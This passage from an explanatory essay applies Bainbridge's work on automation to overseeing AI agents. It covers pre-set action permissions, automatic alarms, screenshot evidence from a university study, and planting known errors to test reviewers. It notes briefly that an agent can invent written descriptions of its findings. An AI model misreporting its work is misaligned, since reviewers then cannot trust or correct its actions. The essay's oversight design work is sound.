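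Vendors stand to gain from this argument, but Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion in 1983. She wrote that the response has to be automatic when a failure develops within seconds. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the process should not be built. She also thought that automatic shutdown was the obvious solution where shutting down is simple and cheap. In security, an example is disconnecting a single laptop from the network. A manager can authorise this kind of response in advance, and an analyst can review it afterwards and reverse it if it was wrong.

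### Oversight of AI agents

An agent working on a task by itself takes too many small actions for a person to review each one carefully. If it takes 400 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing one hour of its work takes three hours and 20 minutes. Reviewers who have to keep up will approve actions without reading them.

An organisation can instead decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take alone, which need approval and which it can't take at all. The system can enforce those limits automatically, so the reviewer sees only the few actions where a wrong decision would do serious harm. The rest still need monitoring. Given what Bainbridge found about attention, automatic alarms should do this, and a person should decide what to do when one goes off.

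The reviewer also needs evidence that is quick to check. The first version of the university's agent described its findings in words, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source it had consulted. Analysts used the agent on 105 tickets over the next two months and kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of them. The model could not invent a screenshot the way it could invent a written description, so an analyst could confirm a finding without repeating the search. The study measured how much of the drafts analysts reused, not how many errors they caught, so the screenshots may have increased their trust more than their accuracy.

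An organisation can directly measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting known errors among the agent's outputs, as Bono did, and counting how many the reviewers catch and how many correct answers they reject. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors, telling reviewers in advance, and removing the errors before they take effect should reduce that risk, though reviewers may be more careful when they know about the test. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the organisation can give them fewer cases or better evidence, or remove the agent's permission to take the action under review.
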